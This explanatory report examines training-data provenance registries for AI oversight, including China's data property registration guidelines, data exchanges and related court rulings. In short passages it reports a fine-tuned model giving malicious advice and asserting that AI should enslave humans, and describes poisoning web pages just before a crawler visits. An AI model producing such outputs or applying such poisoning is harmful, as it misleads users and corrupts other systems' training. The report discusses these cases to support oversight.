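# Training-data provenance registries as a tool of AI oversight

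## What a training-data registry is, and what an overseer would need from it

A training-data registry is a body that collects records of the datasets used to train AI models, keeps them under fixed rules and lets others consult them. Regulators, courts, safety institutes and large buyers of AI systems might use one. The data that goes into a model strongly affects what the model can do, and usually only the developer knows what the data was. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored leading developers on openness and found them least open about training data. Only IBM disclosed which licensed sources it had used.

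China now requires developers to take training data from lawful sources, and the European Union (EU) requires them to publish a summary of it. Singhal (2026) observes in *The Conscience Fallacy* that any enforcement of such rules still relies on the developer's own account.

Other industries already use registries, and *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) surveys several of them to argue that AI should have one. Under the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, companies register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year and supply safety data. The US Federal Select Agent program keeps a national database of organisations that handle certain dangerous germs and toxins. Inspectors confirm what those organisations disclose, and key staff undergo background checks. The comparison with AI is limited because an inspector can find an undeclared vial in a freezer,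 but nobody can read a list of training documents from the file of numbers that a training run produces.

### How data gets into a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a training program gradually adjusts until the model predicts its training examples well. In pretraining, the program uses an enormous body of text, and often images, to produce a model that can continue almost any text. In fine-tuning, part of what laboratories call post-training, the developer continues training on much smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as sample answers and people's rankings of alternative answers. Training data is everything the developer feeds directly into the model at either stage.

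A dataset's size is a poor guide to its importance. Singhal recounts an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a narrow set of insecure computer code. On unrelated prompts, the model then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. A record that listed trillions of words of pretraining text but left out that small dataset would have omitted the data that led to this behavior. Disclosure can also leave out the pretraining data. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, noted in 2024 that companies that publish anything tend to describe their fine-tuning data, although the larger and messier pretraining sets are more likely to contain harmful or copyrighted material.

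A developer may train one model on data from several sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. Some of this data came from public collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, some under commercial licence from rightsholders, and some from private datasets supplied by other parties. Anthropic's own crawler, ClaudeBot, gathered web pages between March 2024 and July 2026. The company also used some users' chats and coding sessions, physical texts it had acquired, and synthetic data, which is text and images generated by other models. The system card for the earlier Claude 4 models, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, also lists data-labelling services and paid contractors.

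These routes leave different evidence. A purchase leaves a contract and a seller whom an inspector can question. A crawl leaves a log if the developer kept one, and a chat has a consent setting. For synthetic data, the evidence is the name of the generating model and the prompts, which are usually stored on the developer's own machines.

A training-data registry leaves out data that a model uses without being trained on it, such as documents it retrieves while answering a question. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) counts anything a model takes in as data, including these documents.

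### Registries, certificates, exchanges and summaries

One dataset can pass through four different arrangements, which makes them easy to confuse. A registration certificate is a document from a Chinese registration agency that states who holds which rights over a described dataset. It covers only the dataset, and the agency can issue one even if nobody ever trains a model on the data. A data exchange is a marketplace, usually state-backed in China, that lists, checks and sells datasets and data services. Its records don't include data that a developer scraped, generated or bought privately.

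A training-data summary describes in general terms the data used to train a particular model. The developer writes it because some laws require it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is meant to provide "a common minimal baseline" for such summaries.

A registry is an institution that could hold the certificates, the exchange's sales records and the developer's summary together, ideally linking each to a particular training run. Most of what it records would be provenance, which the Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* (2025) defines as documentation of a dataset's origin, the changes made to it, its chain of ownership, who may access it and how people use it. Software engineers use "registry" differently. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes a model registry as a store of finished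 models with version numbers, such as the Hugging Face Hub. Developers put models there to distribute them rather than to answer to an overseer.

### What an overseer would ask

The most familiar question is whether a developer trained on a copyrighted work, such as a novelist's book. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to the UK Parliament with 10,463 signatures, Phelan asks for disclosure detailed enough for creators to identify the use of their own work. Current disclosures fall far short of this. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, gives the example of OpenAI's statement under a Californian law, which lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. No author could learn from that list whether her book was included.

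A registry needs to track personal data by individual and date. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that from 25 September 2025 Anthropic could train on people's chats with Claude unless they had opted out, whereas before then they had to opt in. If a user complains that her chats were used even though she had opted out, the overseer has to find out whether they were used in a training run, and which one.

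Planted malicious data is harder, because the harm lies in what someone put into an otherwise unremarkable source. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) discusses attackers who place harmful material on sites that developers scrape. An attacker could change a page shortly before a crawler visits and change it back afterwards, so an inspector would need a copy of the page as the crawler found it, because the web address would lead only to the restored version.

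Hazardous technical content matters most in biology. An overseer might ask whether a model's developer used data on the changes that make a pandemic virus spread more easily. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, write that more than 100 researchers endorsed a call for action after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sets out five tiers of pathogen data, with controls that depend on the tier.

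The last question concerns copying by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A company that suspects a rival of this would want to know which models produced the rival's synthetic data. The EU template calls for the names of any such general-purpose models that are on the market. In its Claude Opus 5 summary, Anthropic listed kinds of model (speech-to-text, language, and vision-language) but named none. It added that some of the data came from its own unreleased models.

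### Four tests for a record

Whatever the question, an overseer can put the record itself to four tests:

- Coverage: does it list all the data that the developer used?
- Accuracy: is what it states about each dataset true?
- Binding: can anyone show that the recorded data, and no other, went into this model?
- Enforcement power: can someone demand the record, check it and impose a consequence?

Binding is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Engineers can in principle rebuild ordinary software from its source and regenerate the build log. Training is random enough that a second run gives a different result, so *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* treats the records from the original run as the only authoritative account of how a model was made. If the developer did not keep them, nobody can recreate them. Accuracy is a related problem. Developers often publish a fact sheet,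 or model card, with a model, but *AIBoMGen* (2026) classes these cards as self-declared statements unless cryptographic checks or outside oversight support them.

OLMo, a family of open language models, shows how a record could pass three tests and fail the fourth. Its developers document the composition of the training corpus, the filtering and the training settings in detail. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes turning such documents into a machine-readable log that links the released model to particular data mixtures and training runs. If such a log were trustworthy, it could satisfy a reader on coverage, accuracy and binding. Enforcement power would still be missing, because OLMo's developers publish voluntarily and no one could require more detail if they described the next release only in general terms.

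By contrast, a regulator can fine a provider for not publishing a summary that the law requires, but the content of these summaries tends to be thin. *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab's running tally of EU summaries, gives those it has graded from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta marks between C+ and D+.

The best-developed proposal for a model registry would require little information about training data. McKernon and colleagues want national governments to keep a confidential database of the most capable models, fine non-compliant developers a percentage of annual turnover, and require businesses to check that any such model they use is registered. Developers would report the amount of training data in tokens, to within 5%, and select its types from a list that includes text, labelled images of people, and genetic data. The executive summary also mentions provenance, but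 the detailed recommendation leaves source and copyright status for later, because McKernon and colleagues expect laboratories to resist such disclosure strongly enough to delay or disrupt the whole scheme.

They may be right about the politics, but the resulting registry has real enforcement power and very thin coverage. Five per cent of ten trillion tokens is 500 billion tokens, enough to leave out every dataset that the five questions above are about. The tick-box for genetic data is the exception, because an overseer could at least use it to see where to look.

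Yalta (2025), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, proposes that regulators set risk caps and permitted ranges for each category of data in the training mix. This would help with balance but would not address a single bad file inside a permitted category. Singhal focuses on giving developers a reason to register. A developer that registered its training practices with a public authority would be assessed against a recognised standard. One that kept them closed would be legally responsible for every reported effect of its model, and would have to prove that its model did not cause a harm.

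### Whether data can serve as a point of control

All of this assumes that an authority can get hold of data. Data is usually compared with computer chips, and the usual reference is Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that four properties make chips governable, and scores data on the same scale. The last column of the table adds the kinds of data that behave most like chips.

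| Property | Chips | Data | Where data comes closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Use in a very large training run |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Unpublished or licensed datasets |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Token counts |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Specialist scientific data |

Chips are easier to detect than data. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that can cover several football fields, and most such sites are visible in satellite images. A dataset is a file, and the disk that holds it looks like any other. Sastry and colleagues concede, though, that finding the building does not reveal what runs inside it. Singhal therefore wants to combine evidence about chips with evidence about data. Finding the chips shows that a run took place but not what data it used. Auditors could check the data with statistical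 tests on the finished model and with canary tokens, which are unique strings that data owners put into their own material to recognise it later. Neither method proves that a developer complied, but both give auditors evidence beyond the developer's word.

Excludability differs between chips and data. A chip's holder can keep everyone else from using it, and a chip running one user's computation is unavailable to the next. Published data has neither feature, because a copy costs almost nothing and the owner has no practical way to recall it. Owners can still keep unpublished data private, hence the middling score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that rules should license the use of data and control access to it, and should not rely on selling custody of it.

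Officials can count chips, measure their speed, and count tokens, but a token count is a weak guide to what the data enables. Gupta and colleagues compare two models on an image benchmark that requires outlining the object a phrase describes. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 out of 100, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. They conclude that rules based on model size or computing power don't account for the role of data. The two models also differ in design and purpose, so the comparison is good evidence that size is a poor proxy for ability but only weak evidence that data explains the gap.

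Web text and advanced chips differ most in who supplies them. Web text comes from everyone who writes online. In 2020, TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML makes.

Hausenloy and colleagues accept much of this but still argue for using data as a point of control. They grant that one person's use of data does not use it up, that owners often cannot exclude others, that copying is easy, and that models increasingly generate substitutes. They propose regulating the firms that produce, aggregate, sell and train on data. Developers and vendors would have to report their datasets, and vendors would have to check who their customers are, much as banks do. The argument is strong where one identifiable firm hands data to another, but weaker for scraped pages, where no sale takes place.

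Synthetic data is the more serious objection, and two of the three authors raise it themselves. Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that it may undermine both data governance and compute governance. If an authority closes off a dataset, a developer with a capable model can generate a replacement without any vendor knowing. An authority also can't wait for uncontrolled stockpiles to go stale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites an estimate that text for training language models has an effective half-life of about seven years, a long time in this industry.

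The case for overseeing AI through chips has weakened somewhat. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe training methods that spread a run across several sites and make it harder to detect, though they think export controls remain useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that most hardware controls monitor training, and that the distinction between training a model and running it may become unreliable as developers use more computation to run models. Data looks like a poor point of control compared with the chips of 2024, but it compares somewhat better as chips become harder to monitor.

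Orr objects that even a complete list of a dataset's contents would not make the developer accountable, because it would not explain why the developer chose the data or how anyone could contest the choice. The objection is fair when the concern is bias or whose work a developer takes. It matters less to an inspector looking for pathogen data, who needs to know whether the data is there, not why the developer chose it.

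Control also looks most feasible for pathogen data. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a US National Academies report, notes that good, well-curated biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Scarce data has few holders, which makes it easier to regulate. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the researchers behind the tiered scheme would restrict only a narrow band of biological data. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the scheme and asks how it would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Vaccine developers needed the new virus's sequence at once, so an authority that restricted such data would need a way to give them access within hours.

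## How a dataset is registered in China

China set up data registration to help companies trade data, and its usefulness for overseeing AI is a by-product. The policy dates from 2022, when the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions usually known as the Data Twenty Measures. The Measures separate three rights: to hold data, to process and use it, and to commercialise it by supplying it to others through sale, licence or similar means. They give nobody exclusive ownership of data, as Huang, Fan and Song of Zhejiang University point out in their 2026 guide to the system.

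*数据也有“身份证”了 我国正式推行数据产权登记制度* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, explains the split with the example of a carmaker that lawfully collects data on its production schedules and parts orders, and so has all three rights. If the carmaker lets a bank analyse the data to decide on a loan, the bank acquires a right to use it. If it authorises a broker to sell the data, the broker acquires a right to commercialise it. The carmaker keeps everything it had, because copying data leaves the original intact. Any number of parties can hold the same right over the same data at once, so an overseer cannot infer from one company's certificate who else has the data.

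Three authorities have built separate systems on this basis. The China National Intellectual Property Administration, which handles patents and trademarks, runs regional pilots that register data intellectual property. The pilots cover only lawfully acquired data that has been processed by algorithm, has commercial value and reflects intellectual effort. The National Data Administration (NDA), founded in October 2023, is responsible for registering data property rights, which can also cover raw data. The Ministry of Finance has rules for treating data as an asset in company accounts. The credit analysts 王 and 田 (2026) report in *数据资产全过程管理试点收官年观察* that 27 listed companies in Beijing had put data on their balance sheets by the end of 2025, more than in any other part of China. A balance sheet gives the data's value but doesn't list the data, so it is the least useful of the three to an auditor.

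*面向全国一体化数据市场的登记模式探索* (王 and 曾, 2026) describes how some local registries that grew up under these systems combined property rights and intellectual property in one registration, while others registered property rights alone. A company that had registered a dataset in one province might have to go through another review to sell it in another.

### The agencies

The NDA's remedy was *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）*, a set of trial guidelines for registering data property rights nationwide. MLex's *China's trial data-property registry aims to lower costs for data trading* (2026) reports that they were published on Saturday 4 July and that one aim is to reduce repeated compliance checks. The final text differs in several places that matter to an auditor from an April draft, which is translated into English in China IP Law Update's *China’s National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property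 Registration (Trial)* (2026).

A registration agency must be a legal entity established in China with at least two years' experience of registering data or helping it circulate. If it is a company, it needs paid-up capital of at least 100 million yuan. The agency also needs a full-time review team whose members have worked for three years or more in data, law or a related field. A provincial data authority recommends candidates and the NDA chooses among them. The chosen agencies can take applications from anywhere in the country. An agency may not register its own data with itself, and it must keep its files for at least twenty years.

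The NDA has appointed three agencies: the Beijing International Big Data Exchange, the Shanghai Data Exchange and the Shenzhen Data Exchange. Luan Jie, who heads the NDA's policy and planning department, explained the choice in 人民日报's *全国统一的数据产权登记制度正式实施 数据流通交易“有证可依”* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's daily newspaper. She said that Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong had strong digital economies and had already tried out registration procedures.

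Letting an exchange act as a registration agency creates a conflict of interest, because the exchange benefits when more data comes to market and rejecting applicants reduces the supply. In the English translation, the April draft would have barred agencies from providing data for profit. The final text drops that ban. It forbids activities that would compromise an agency's impartiality and forbids using registration for improper gain, but an exchange can still run its marketplace while reviewing applications.

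The final text is stricter than the draft on record-keeping. An agency that wants to leave the business must give six months' notice, up from two, and hand all its files to another agency that the provincial authority designates. Under the draft, an agency that left but still existed would have kept its files. Someone investigating a model years after its release is more likely to find the files under the final rule.

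### What an applicant files

Any person, company or unincorporated organisation may apply to register a dataset. Registration is voluntary, so a developer can train a model without registering any of its datasets, and the lack of a certificate does not show whether the data was lawful. Data that party and government bodies collect in their work cannot be registered. Products that companies develop from public data under official authorisation can be, but only after they are registered on a separate platform for public data.

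For a first registration the applicant submits a form, proof of identity, proof of having obtained the data lawfully, a sample and a description. The model form in the guidelines has fields for:

- the dataset's name, in no more than about 40 characters, giving its period, region, industry, content and type (one example translates as "2024 national aerial-equipment rental dataset")
- an overview of up to about 400 characters
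- industry, region, period covered and how often the data changes
- the type of source, from four options
- volume, in records or terabytes, and format
- restrictions, such as who may buy the data, and whether they may resell it or send it abroad
- the names of the rights holders, with each one's rights and their duration

The form has no field for a model, and an applicant need not say whether anyone has trained a model on the data or intends to, so an inspector cannot search the registry by model. The closest substitute is the rights-holder field, which may list a developer that held a licence at the time of filing. Later licensees will probably not appear there, because the procedure for changing an entry covers the applicant's details and the description of the data, and the procedure for transfers applies only when the seller keeps no part of the right it transfers. A licensee could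 register its own right to use the data but is not required to.

### What the agency checks

The agency has three working days to accept the application or send it back for correction. If it misses the deadline, the application counts as accepted. Reviewers then have ten working days to carry out what the guidelines call a reasonable and prudent review, and they can extend this by up to ten more for large or complicated datasets. They check whether the description is accurate, the source is lawful and the rights are clear. They may ask for more evidence or contact third parties, and they can end the process if the applicant has no further proof and they cannot lawfully verify the facts themselves.

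When checking accuracy, the guidelines direct reviewers to focus on whether the dataset's name is concise, accurate and unambiguous. Reviewers have a sample and a description, and no step requires them to examine the whole dataset. A collection of ten million web pages could pass with a correct name and a representative sample, even if a few thousand pages contained something that neither revealed. An applicant could also register the small harmful fine-tuning set in Singhal's example by including it in a larger dataset.

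The review of sources goes further, and the test depends on how the applicant got the data.

| Source | What reviewers check | Rights the applicant can register |
|---|---|---|
| Collected or generated | Whether the collection was lawful | All three |
| Obtained by contract | Whether the contract gives the applicant the rights | Whatever the contract gives |
| Scraped from public sources by a program | Whether the data was public and the method lawful | Holding and use; all three for a product that does not substantially replace the source's own |
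| Derived from other data | Whether the applicant could use the original, and who owns the result | All three |

If a contract is unclear about rights, the agency can ask the parties to add a clause or decide the question itself. Contractors who process data for someone else, such as labelling companies, generally cannot register rights in it unless their contract or a law gives them those rights. When the data includes personal information, reviewers must also consider whether the applicant complied with China's privacy law.

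The rules on scraping forbid breaking into a network, disrupting a service, defeating effective technical protections or harming anyone's lawful interests. The guidelines ask only for material showing lawful acquisition and do not mention crawl logs, which would be the obvious evidence. Reviewers may struggle to tell months later whether a crawler went round a site's defences. The article in 人民日报 acknowledges that the review standards for scraped and derived data still need more detail, and that few people have the necessary mix of technical, legal and practical knowledge.

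邓 (2026), in *公共数据资源登记的制度缺漏及因应*, finds a similar weakness in the separate registry for public data. Agencies there check the form of an application, and 邓 argues that such checks can hardly catch substantive dangers. 邓 proposes adding substantive checks to the formal review and bringing in market specialists to carry them out. The property-rights guidelines already go somewhat beyond a formal check, though how far will depend on the reviewers.

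### Derived data

Much of the data used to train models today has been handled by several parties, so the rule on derived data matters to auditors. The guidelines define derived data as data that has been processed through expert work, such as modelling or extracting key information, in a way that substantially changes its content, form or structure and makes it significantly more valuable. Whoever processed it must have had the right to use the original.

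Reviewers establish that right and then look for a contract that settles who owns the result. If there is none, they check whether the new data differs in substance from the old and is worth markedly more. If both are true, the processor can register all three rights, including the right to sell.

Suppose a developer has a licence to use a hospital's anonymised case notes but not to pass them on, and turns the notes into 50,000 questions and answers for fine-tuning a medical model. If the licence does not cover ownership of derived data, the developer can probably register the question set as its own and sell it to other developers. This makes commercial sense because the developer did the work, but it makes the data harder for an auditor to trace. The new form would list the source as "derived", but it has no field for the original dataset's certificate number, so a buyer could not trace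 the data to the hospital from its copy of the certificate. The agency's own file might identify the hospital if the developer supplied the licence as proof.

The same gap affects synthetic data. The guidelines do not mention text or images that an AI model has generated. An applicant could plausibly classify such data as either generated or derived, and neither choice involves naming the model that produced it. A certificate would therefore be of little help to a company trying to establish whether a rival had distilled its model.

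### From public notice to certificate

If the agency finds no reason to refuse, it posts a notice on the NDA's national registration system for five working days, giving the applicant's details, the dataset's name and overview, and any restrictions. Anyone who objects must give reasons and supporting material, and the agency has ten working days to investigate. The notice gives outsiders a small chance to spot a false claim. A novelist who reads that a company has registered a collection of contemporary Chinese fiction will not learn from a 400-character overview whether her book is in it. An applicant with a good reason can ask the agency not to publish the notice.

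Reviewers must refuse an application if registration could endanger national security or the public interest, if the data's source was unlawful, if a dispute over the rights is unresolved, or if the applicant lied. Refusal denies the applicant a certificate but does not bar use of the data. The registry may therefore be least complete for the datasets that overseers have most reason to examine. For example, reviewers would probably refuse to register a dataset on making viruses more transmissible, and a developer who expected that would have no reason to apply.

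After the notice period, the agency stores the main facts of the registration in the national system, in a form that nobody should be able to alter. The registration takes effect at that moment. At this stage the applicant may supply a watermark, which is a hidden mark in the data, or a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a file. The code changes if the file is altered in any way.

For an auditor, the optional fingerprint is the weakest point in the design. Without one, a certificate identifies a dataset by its name, size and description, which many different files could fit, so an inspector could not establish that a developer's training file was the one the agency had reviewed. With a fingerprint, she could compute the file's code and check it against the certificate in minutes. A single fingerprint would not suit every dataset, since the form allows for data that changes daily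 and any update produces a new code. But the NDA could have required one for fixed datasets, where it would take the applicant very little effort.

The agency then issues the certificate, which has a standard 15-character number made up of codes for the region, agency and month, and a serial number. If the certificate differs from the stored record, the stored record prevails. Anyone can check a certificate on the national system. The guidelines don't require developers to cite certificate numbers in their training-data summaries, but if developers had to do so, an overseer could trace a model to the registered datasets used to train it.

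A certificate normally lasts up to five years, and the holder can renew it in the last six months. Training text can stay useful for more than five years, so some certificates will lapse while the data is still in use. The twenty-year rule requires the files to be kept for longer.

The agency faces heavier liability than the applicant. An agency that registers an ineligible dataset deliberately or through gross negligence, or that tampers with records, is ordered to correct the fault and suspended from publishing on the national system. In serious cases it is removed from the national list. An applicant who obtains a certificate by fraud must compensate anyone harmed and is liable under any other laws the conduct breaks. The guidelines set no fine for applicants, so a company that misdescribed a dataset without causing provable loss would face little risk under them.

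### What an investigator could get

The agency's file is more useful to an investigator than the certificate because it should contain the applicant's proof of lawful acquisition, the data sample and any further evidence the reviewers requested. Under the guidelines, state bodies may consult and copy files relevant to a matter they are investigating, to the extent that other laws allow. They must state their purpose and use the files only for that purpose. Applicants and people with a legal interest may also see the material they need, but the general public can see only what the national system publishes.

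An official who doubts a developer's claim to have bought a speech corpus could ask the agency for the documents supporting the seller's certificate and find out whether the seller had the right to sell it. She would first have to learn which corpus to ask about from the developer, a tip or tests on the finished model.

Most commercial buyers will not do such checks. Firms that provide data-trading services must accept a certificate and may not review the data again without good reason. This saves money, as the NDA intended, but it also makes an agency's mistake less likely to be found later.

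### How many datasets have certificates

The national system began trial operation on 11 September 2026 with a first batch of 56 certificates on public notice. State television reporters 吴 and 刘 (2026) reported on 21 September, in *56家企业和机构获得我国首批数据产权“身份证”*, that agencies were issuing the certificates. Shenzhen Airlines registered its aircraft maintenance data, which it hopes to use to develop fault-prediction services for other airlines. More than 15 of the 56 certificates relate to AI. One covers a dataset from the retailer JD.com for embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. JD.com's product manager told the reporters that the company would use it to train models. An overseer needs this link between data and model, but it came from an interview because the registration form has no place for it.

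高 (2026) reports in *一张数据凭证，背后有何资产红利？* that the Shanghai exchange had issued 15 certificates by 20 November. It is unclear whether these are among the 56. The older pilots are much larger. Huang and colleagues have gathered counts for several of them, and *Shanghai's data product IP registrations surpass 1,000* (Shanghai Intellectual Property Administration, 2026) and *Hunan has issued 17 data property registration certificates* (GMT8 Press, 2026) provide two more counts.

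| System | Place | Applications | Certificates | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data intellectual property | 17 pilot regions | Over 100,000 | Over 48,000 | End of 2025 | Huang and colleagues |
| Data intellectual property | Zhejiang | Over 80,000 | Over 31,000 | April 2026 | Huang and colleagues |
| Data intellectual property | Shanghai | 1,518 | 1,097 | February 2026 | Shanghai Intellectual Property Administration |
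| Property rights, local pilot | Hangzhou | Not given | Over 300 | April 2026 | Huang and colleagues |
| Property rights, local pilot | Xiamen | Not given | 83 | February 2026 | Huang and colleagues |
| Property rights, local pilot | Hunan | Not given | 17 | June 2026 | GMT8 Press |
| Property rights, July guidelines | National | Not given | First batch of 56 | September 2026 | 吴 and 刘 |

The gap between applications and certificates is not a refusal rate, because some applications were still under review. The Zhejiang figure is nearly two thirds of the whole programme's total four months earlier, so the national total mostly reflects one rich coastal province.

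Most certificates seem to cover ordinary business datasets rather than the kind of data used to train large models. In a 2025 survey of 1,049 registrants in Zhejiang, more than half said they would have sold their registered data for less than 100,000 yuan. Software, retail and manufacturing firms were the most common registrants, and most registrants who had used the data commercially had built it into their own products. Shanghai's pilot is closer to AI, with AI and biomedicine together accounting for over 80% of applications.

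Shanghai also allows a company to register an AI model, as a "data technical algorithm". According to the Shanghai Municipal Development and Reform Commission's *How to register data product IP*, the procedure is free. The applicant submits a form, a summary, an account of the processing and innovation involved, and a description of uses. A 15-day notice follows, and the certificate lasts three years. The same registry can hold both a model and the datasets used to train it, but the required documents do not include a list of the model's training data, so the entries could remain unconnected.

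In 2025, China had more than 110,000 datasets that its officials class as high-quality. Even if every certificate from the data intellectual property pilots covered one of them, which is unlikely, more than half would have no certificate.

### Certificates in court

Chinese courts had begun to rule on data certificates before the July guidelines. The leading case is a dispute between two data companies, DataTang of Beijing and Yinmu of Shanghai. DataTang had recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech with the speakers' authorisation and registered the corpus as data intellectual property. Yinmu put about 200 hours of the recordings on its website to attract users, and DataTang sued for more than 700,000 yuan.

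The Beijing Internet Court held that the recordings were a trade secret and awarded 102,300 yuan. On appeal, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found that they were not a trade secret, because DataTang had already made the 200 hours public under a Creative Commons licence that ruled out commercial use. It also found the selection of recordings not original enough for copyright to apply. It still upheld the award, finding that Yinmu had competed unfairly by breaking the terms of the licence and exploiting DataTang's investment.

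The certificate served as evidence that DataTang had a lawful interest in the recordings. In its summary of the case, translated in China IP Law Update's *Beijing IP Court Releases 2024 Annual Cases* (2025), the court treats a certificate as preliminary evidence that the holder has an interest in the data and obtained it lawfully. The court adds that other evidence can rebut a certificate, that its weight depends on the agency's qualifications, its review standards and what it registered, and that a company without one can still prove its rights by other means. Wu and Dong (2025), in *Data Intellectual Property Registration and Remedies*, note that this was the first ruling to clarify a certificate's value as evidence.

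Huang and colleagues describe the other reported case, which involved much more money. Alibaba, which owns the Taobao marketplace, sells a business analytics service to merchants. A company called Taoshu had systematically extracted analytics from the service and resold them. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court found the misconduct deliberate and serious, and awarded the full 30 million yuan that the plaintiffs had claimed, including punitive damages. It based liability on trade-secret and unfair-competition law, and again accepted the certificate as important evidence that the plaintiffs had obtained and held the data lawfully.

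In both cases the certificate helped a data owner against a company that had copied its data, but a developer could also use one against an overseer. 科技日报's *数据也可申请全国通用“身份证”了* (2026) quotes Li Zhenjun, a director of the Beijing exchange, as expecting certificates to serve as evidence of rights in administrative enforcement as well as in court. If officials suspected that a developer had scraped a corpus unlawfully, the developer could produce its certificate, and the officials would have to find evidence to overcome it. How hard that would be depends largely on the second of the Beijing court's limits. A certificate based on a crawl log and a signed licence ought to carry weight, and one based on a name and a sample should carry very little, but the two certificates would look the same.

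## How much data passes through China's data exchanges

A sale on a Chinese data exchange could give an overseer better evidence than a registration certificate, because the buyer is named and has to state what the data is for. How useful that evidence is depends on how much training data developers buy on the exchanges.

### From listing to delivery

Shenzhen's Development and Reform Commission set out the steps in its interim measures, *深圳市数据交易管理暂行办法* (2023). A seller must be a data merchant (a company that collects or processes data for sale) or find one to sponsor it. The merchant files a compliance report from an outside firm and an account of where the data came from, what uses the source authorised and how the data has been processed. The measures ban the sale of some data, including data that is enough by itself to identify a particular person.

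The seller describes the product, its uses and its pricing, and supplies a sample. The buyer states its industry, the data it needs and the intended use. The exchange checks both submissions, matches the two parties and lets the buyer try the sample in a test environment. It reviews and keeps a copy of the contract, which must state the data's purpose, quality, price and period of use. A bank or payment company settles the payment. The exchange must keep a complete log of the transaction for at least thirty years.

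If a developer bought a speech corpus this way, an investigator could learn from the log who sold it, when, and for what declared purpose, which the registration form has no field for. The city's supervisory group can inspect the exchange without notice and copy its files, so the investigator would not need the developer's cooperation. But the log would not show whether the developer kept to the declared purpose. Buyers are required to, but there is no check after delivery, and a corpus bought for a customer-service product could end up in a general-purpose model.

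Shanghai's rules are similar. The Shanghai Municipal Economy and Information Technology Commission's *Interim Procedures of Shanghai Municipality for the Administration of Data Trading Venues* (2023) require an exchange to store its data for at least twenty years, report its trades every month and give the regulator remote access to its systems. The regulator can cancel irregular listings and, with the city government's approval, close the exchange. These powers apply to the exchange, not to developers that buy data there. Shanghai's rules expired in April 2025 and Shenzhen's around the start of March 2026, so current practice may differ in detail.

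The compliance review is the weakest step. Legal scholars 侯 and 施 (2026) note in *数据交易所的双重属性及规则建构* that the Shanghai exchange reviews only the form of a listing and leaves the substance to service firms. The Guiyang exchange, the country's oldest, reviews the substance only of how sellers processed the data. Under the Shanghai procedures, the trading parties choose their own service firm and agree on its fee, so a seller can look for a lenient firm.

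Exchanges came to depend on such firms as the exchanges moved from simple brokerage to supervising whole transactions, with third parties certifying buyers and sellers and checking that products comply with security and privacy law (He and Arcesati 2023). When Shenzhen's market regulator (深圳市市场监督管理局) explained its new standard for compliance assessments, it acknowledged that data trading had lacked both compliance standards and a system of third-party assessment.

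### Trading volumes

*The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff brief for the US Congress from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, has the most convenient collection of figures. The table gives its figures for the larger exchanges, in yuan.

| Exchange | Volume in 2023 | Total since opening |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 5 billion | Not given |
| Guiyang | 2 billion | 5 billion to August 2024 |
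| Beijing | 2 billion | 4.5 billion to June 2024 |
| Shanghai | 1.1 billion | 2.5 billion to June 2024 |
| Zhejiang and Hangzhou, combined | Not given | 6 billion to end of 2024 |
| Zhengzhou | Not given | 4.2 billion to end of 2025 |
| Fujian | Not given | 3 billion to end of 2024 |
| Guangzhou | Not given | 2.5 billion to end of 2023 |

The same brief reports that the share of data transactions made on official exchanges or registered with one rose from under 5% in 2021 to around 20% in 2024. The early figure is plausible, because TMTPost's *China’s State-owned Companies to Reshuffle the Deck of Data Trading* puts the market at 54.5 billion yuan in 2020, with 96% of it off the exchanges.

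The later figure seems to come from official estimates for 2024. According to Digital China Summit's *China's Data Market Transaction Volume Grew by Over 30% Year-on-Year Last Year* (2025), the National Data Administration estimated the whole market at more than 160 billion yuan. CTILS's *A Preliminary Discussion on International Rules for Data Trade* gives the exchanges' part as more than 30 billion yuan, "including registered transactions". Dividing the exchanges' part by the whole market gives about 19%.

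A registered transaction is a deal that the parties report to an exchange, whether or not the exchange arranged it. The registration could be useful to an overseer if the exchange holds the contract, but she can't assume that it does, or that anyone there reviewed the data. Without separate figures for the two kinds of transaction, the 20% could reflect growth in the market or just more reporting of private deals.

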